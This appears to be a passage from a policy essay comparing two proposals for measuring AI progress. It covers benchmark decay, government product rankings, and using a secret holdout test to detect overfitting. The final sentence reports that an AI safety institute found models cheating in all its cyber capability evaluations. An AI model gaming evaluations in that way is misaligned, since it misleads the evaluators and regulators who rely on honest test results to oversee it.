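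A model learns from a test only if its training includes that test or something similar, so Gasser and colleagues overstate the link when they write that benchmarks directly shape what a model is trained to maximise. Training is also unlikely to distort many of the measures that Whittlestone and Clark proposed, because no developer trains a model to change a figure such as the Census Bureau's AI adoption rate. These measures can still fail in other ways, as when the Bureau changed its question or companies stopped disclosing the size of their models, so regular reviews would be useful for them too.

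The two proposals conflict most over rankings. Whittlestone and Clark want governments to rank products, for instance by fairness, so that companies compete for the top places. This deliberately turns the measure into a target, and Gasser and colleagues expect a measure to become less reliable when that happens.

A government could get some of the benefit and still detect the decay by running a second, secret test that doesn't count towards the ranking. Suppose the average product scores 70 on both tests at first, and two years later scores 90 on the public test and 73 on the secret one. If the tests are equally hard, only three of the 20 points reflect an improvement that carries over to new questions, and the government should replace the public test.

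A sunset clause could let a company escape scrutiny for a time if a test expired before its replacement was ready. The agency could prevent this by keeping the old test in force until it has run both tests on the same products. Running both would also keep the record of progress continuous.

Replacing tests, comparing them and watching them for signs of decay all require the permanent expert staff that Whittlestone and Clark asked for. Their proposal and the one by Gasser and colleagues both call for several measures, continued testing after release, and standards that companies don't control. The AI Security Institute already does some of what Gasser and colleagues recommend. In July 2026 it reported finding models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, which it could discover only by examining its own tests.
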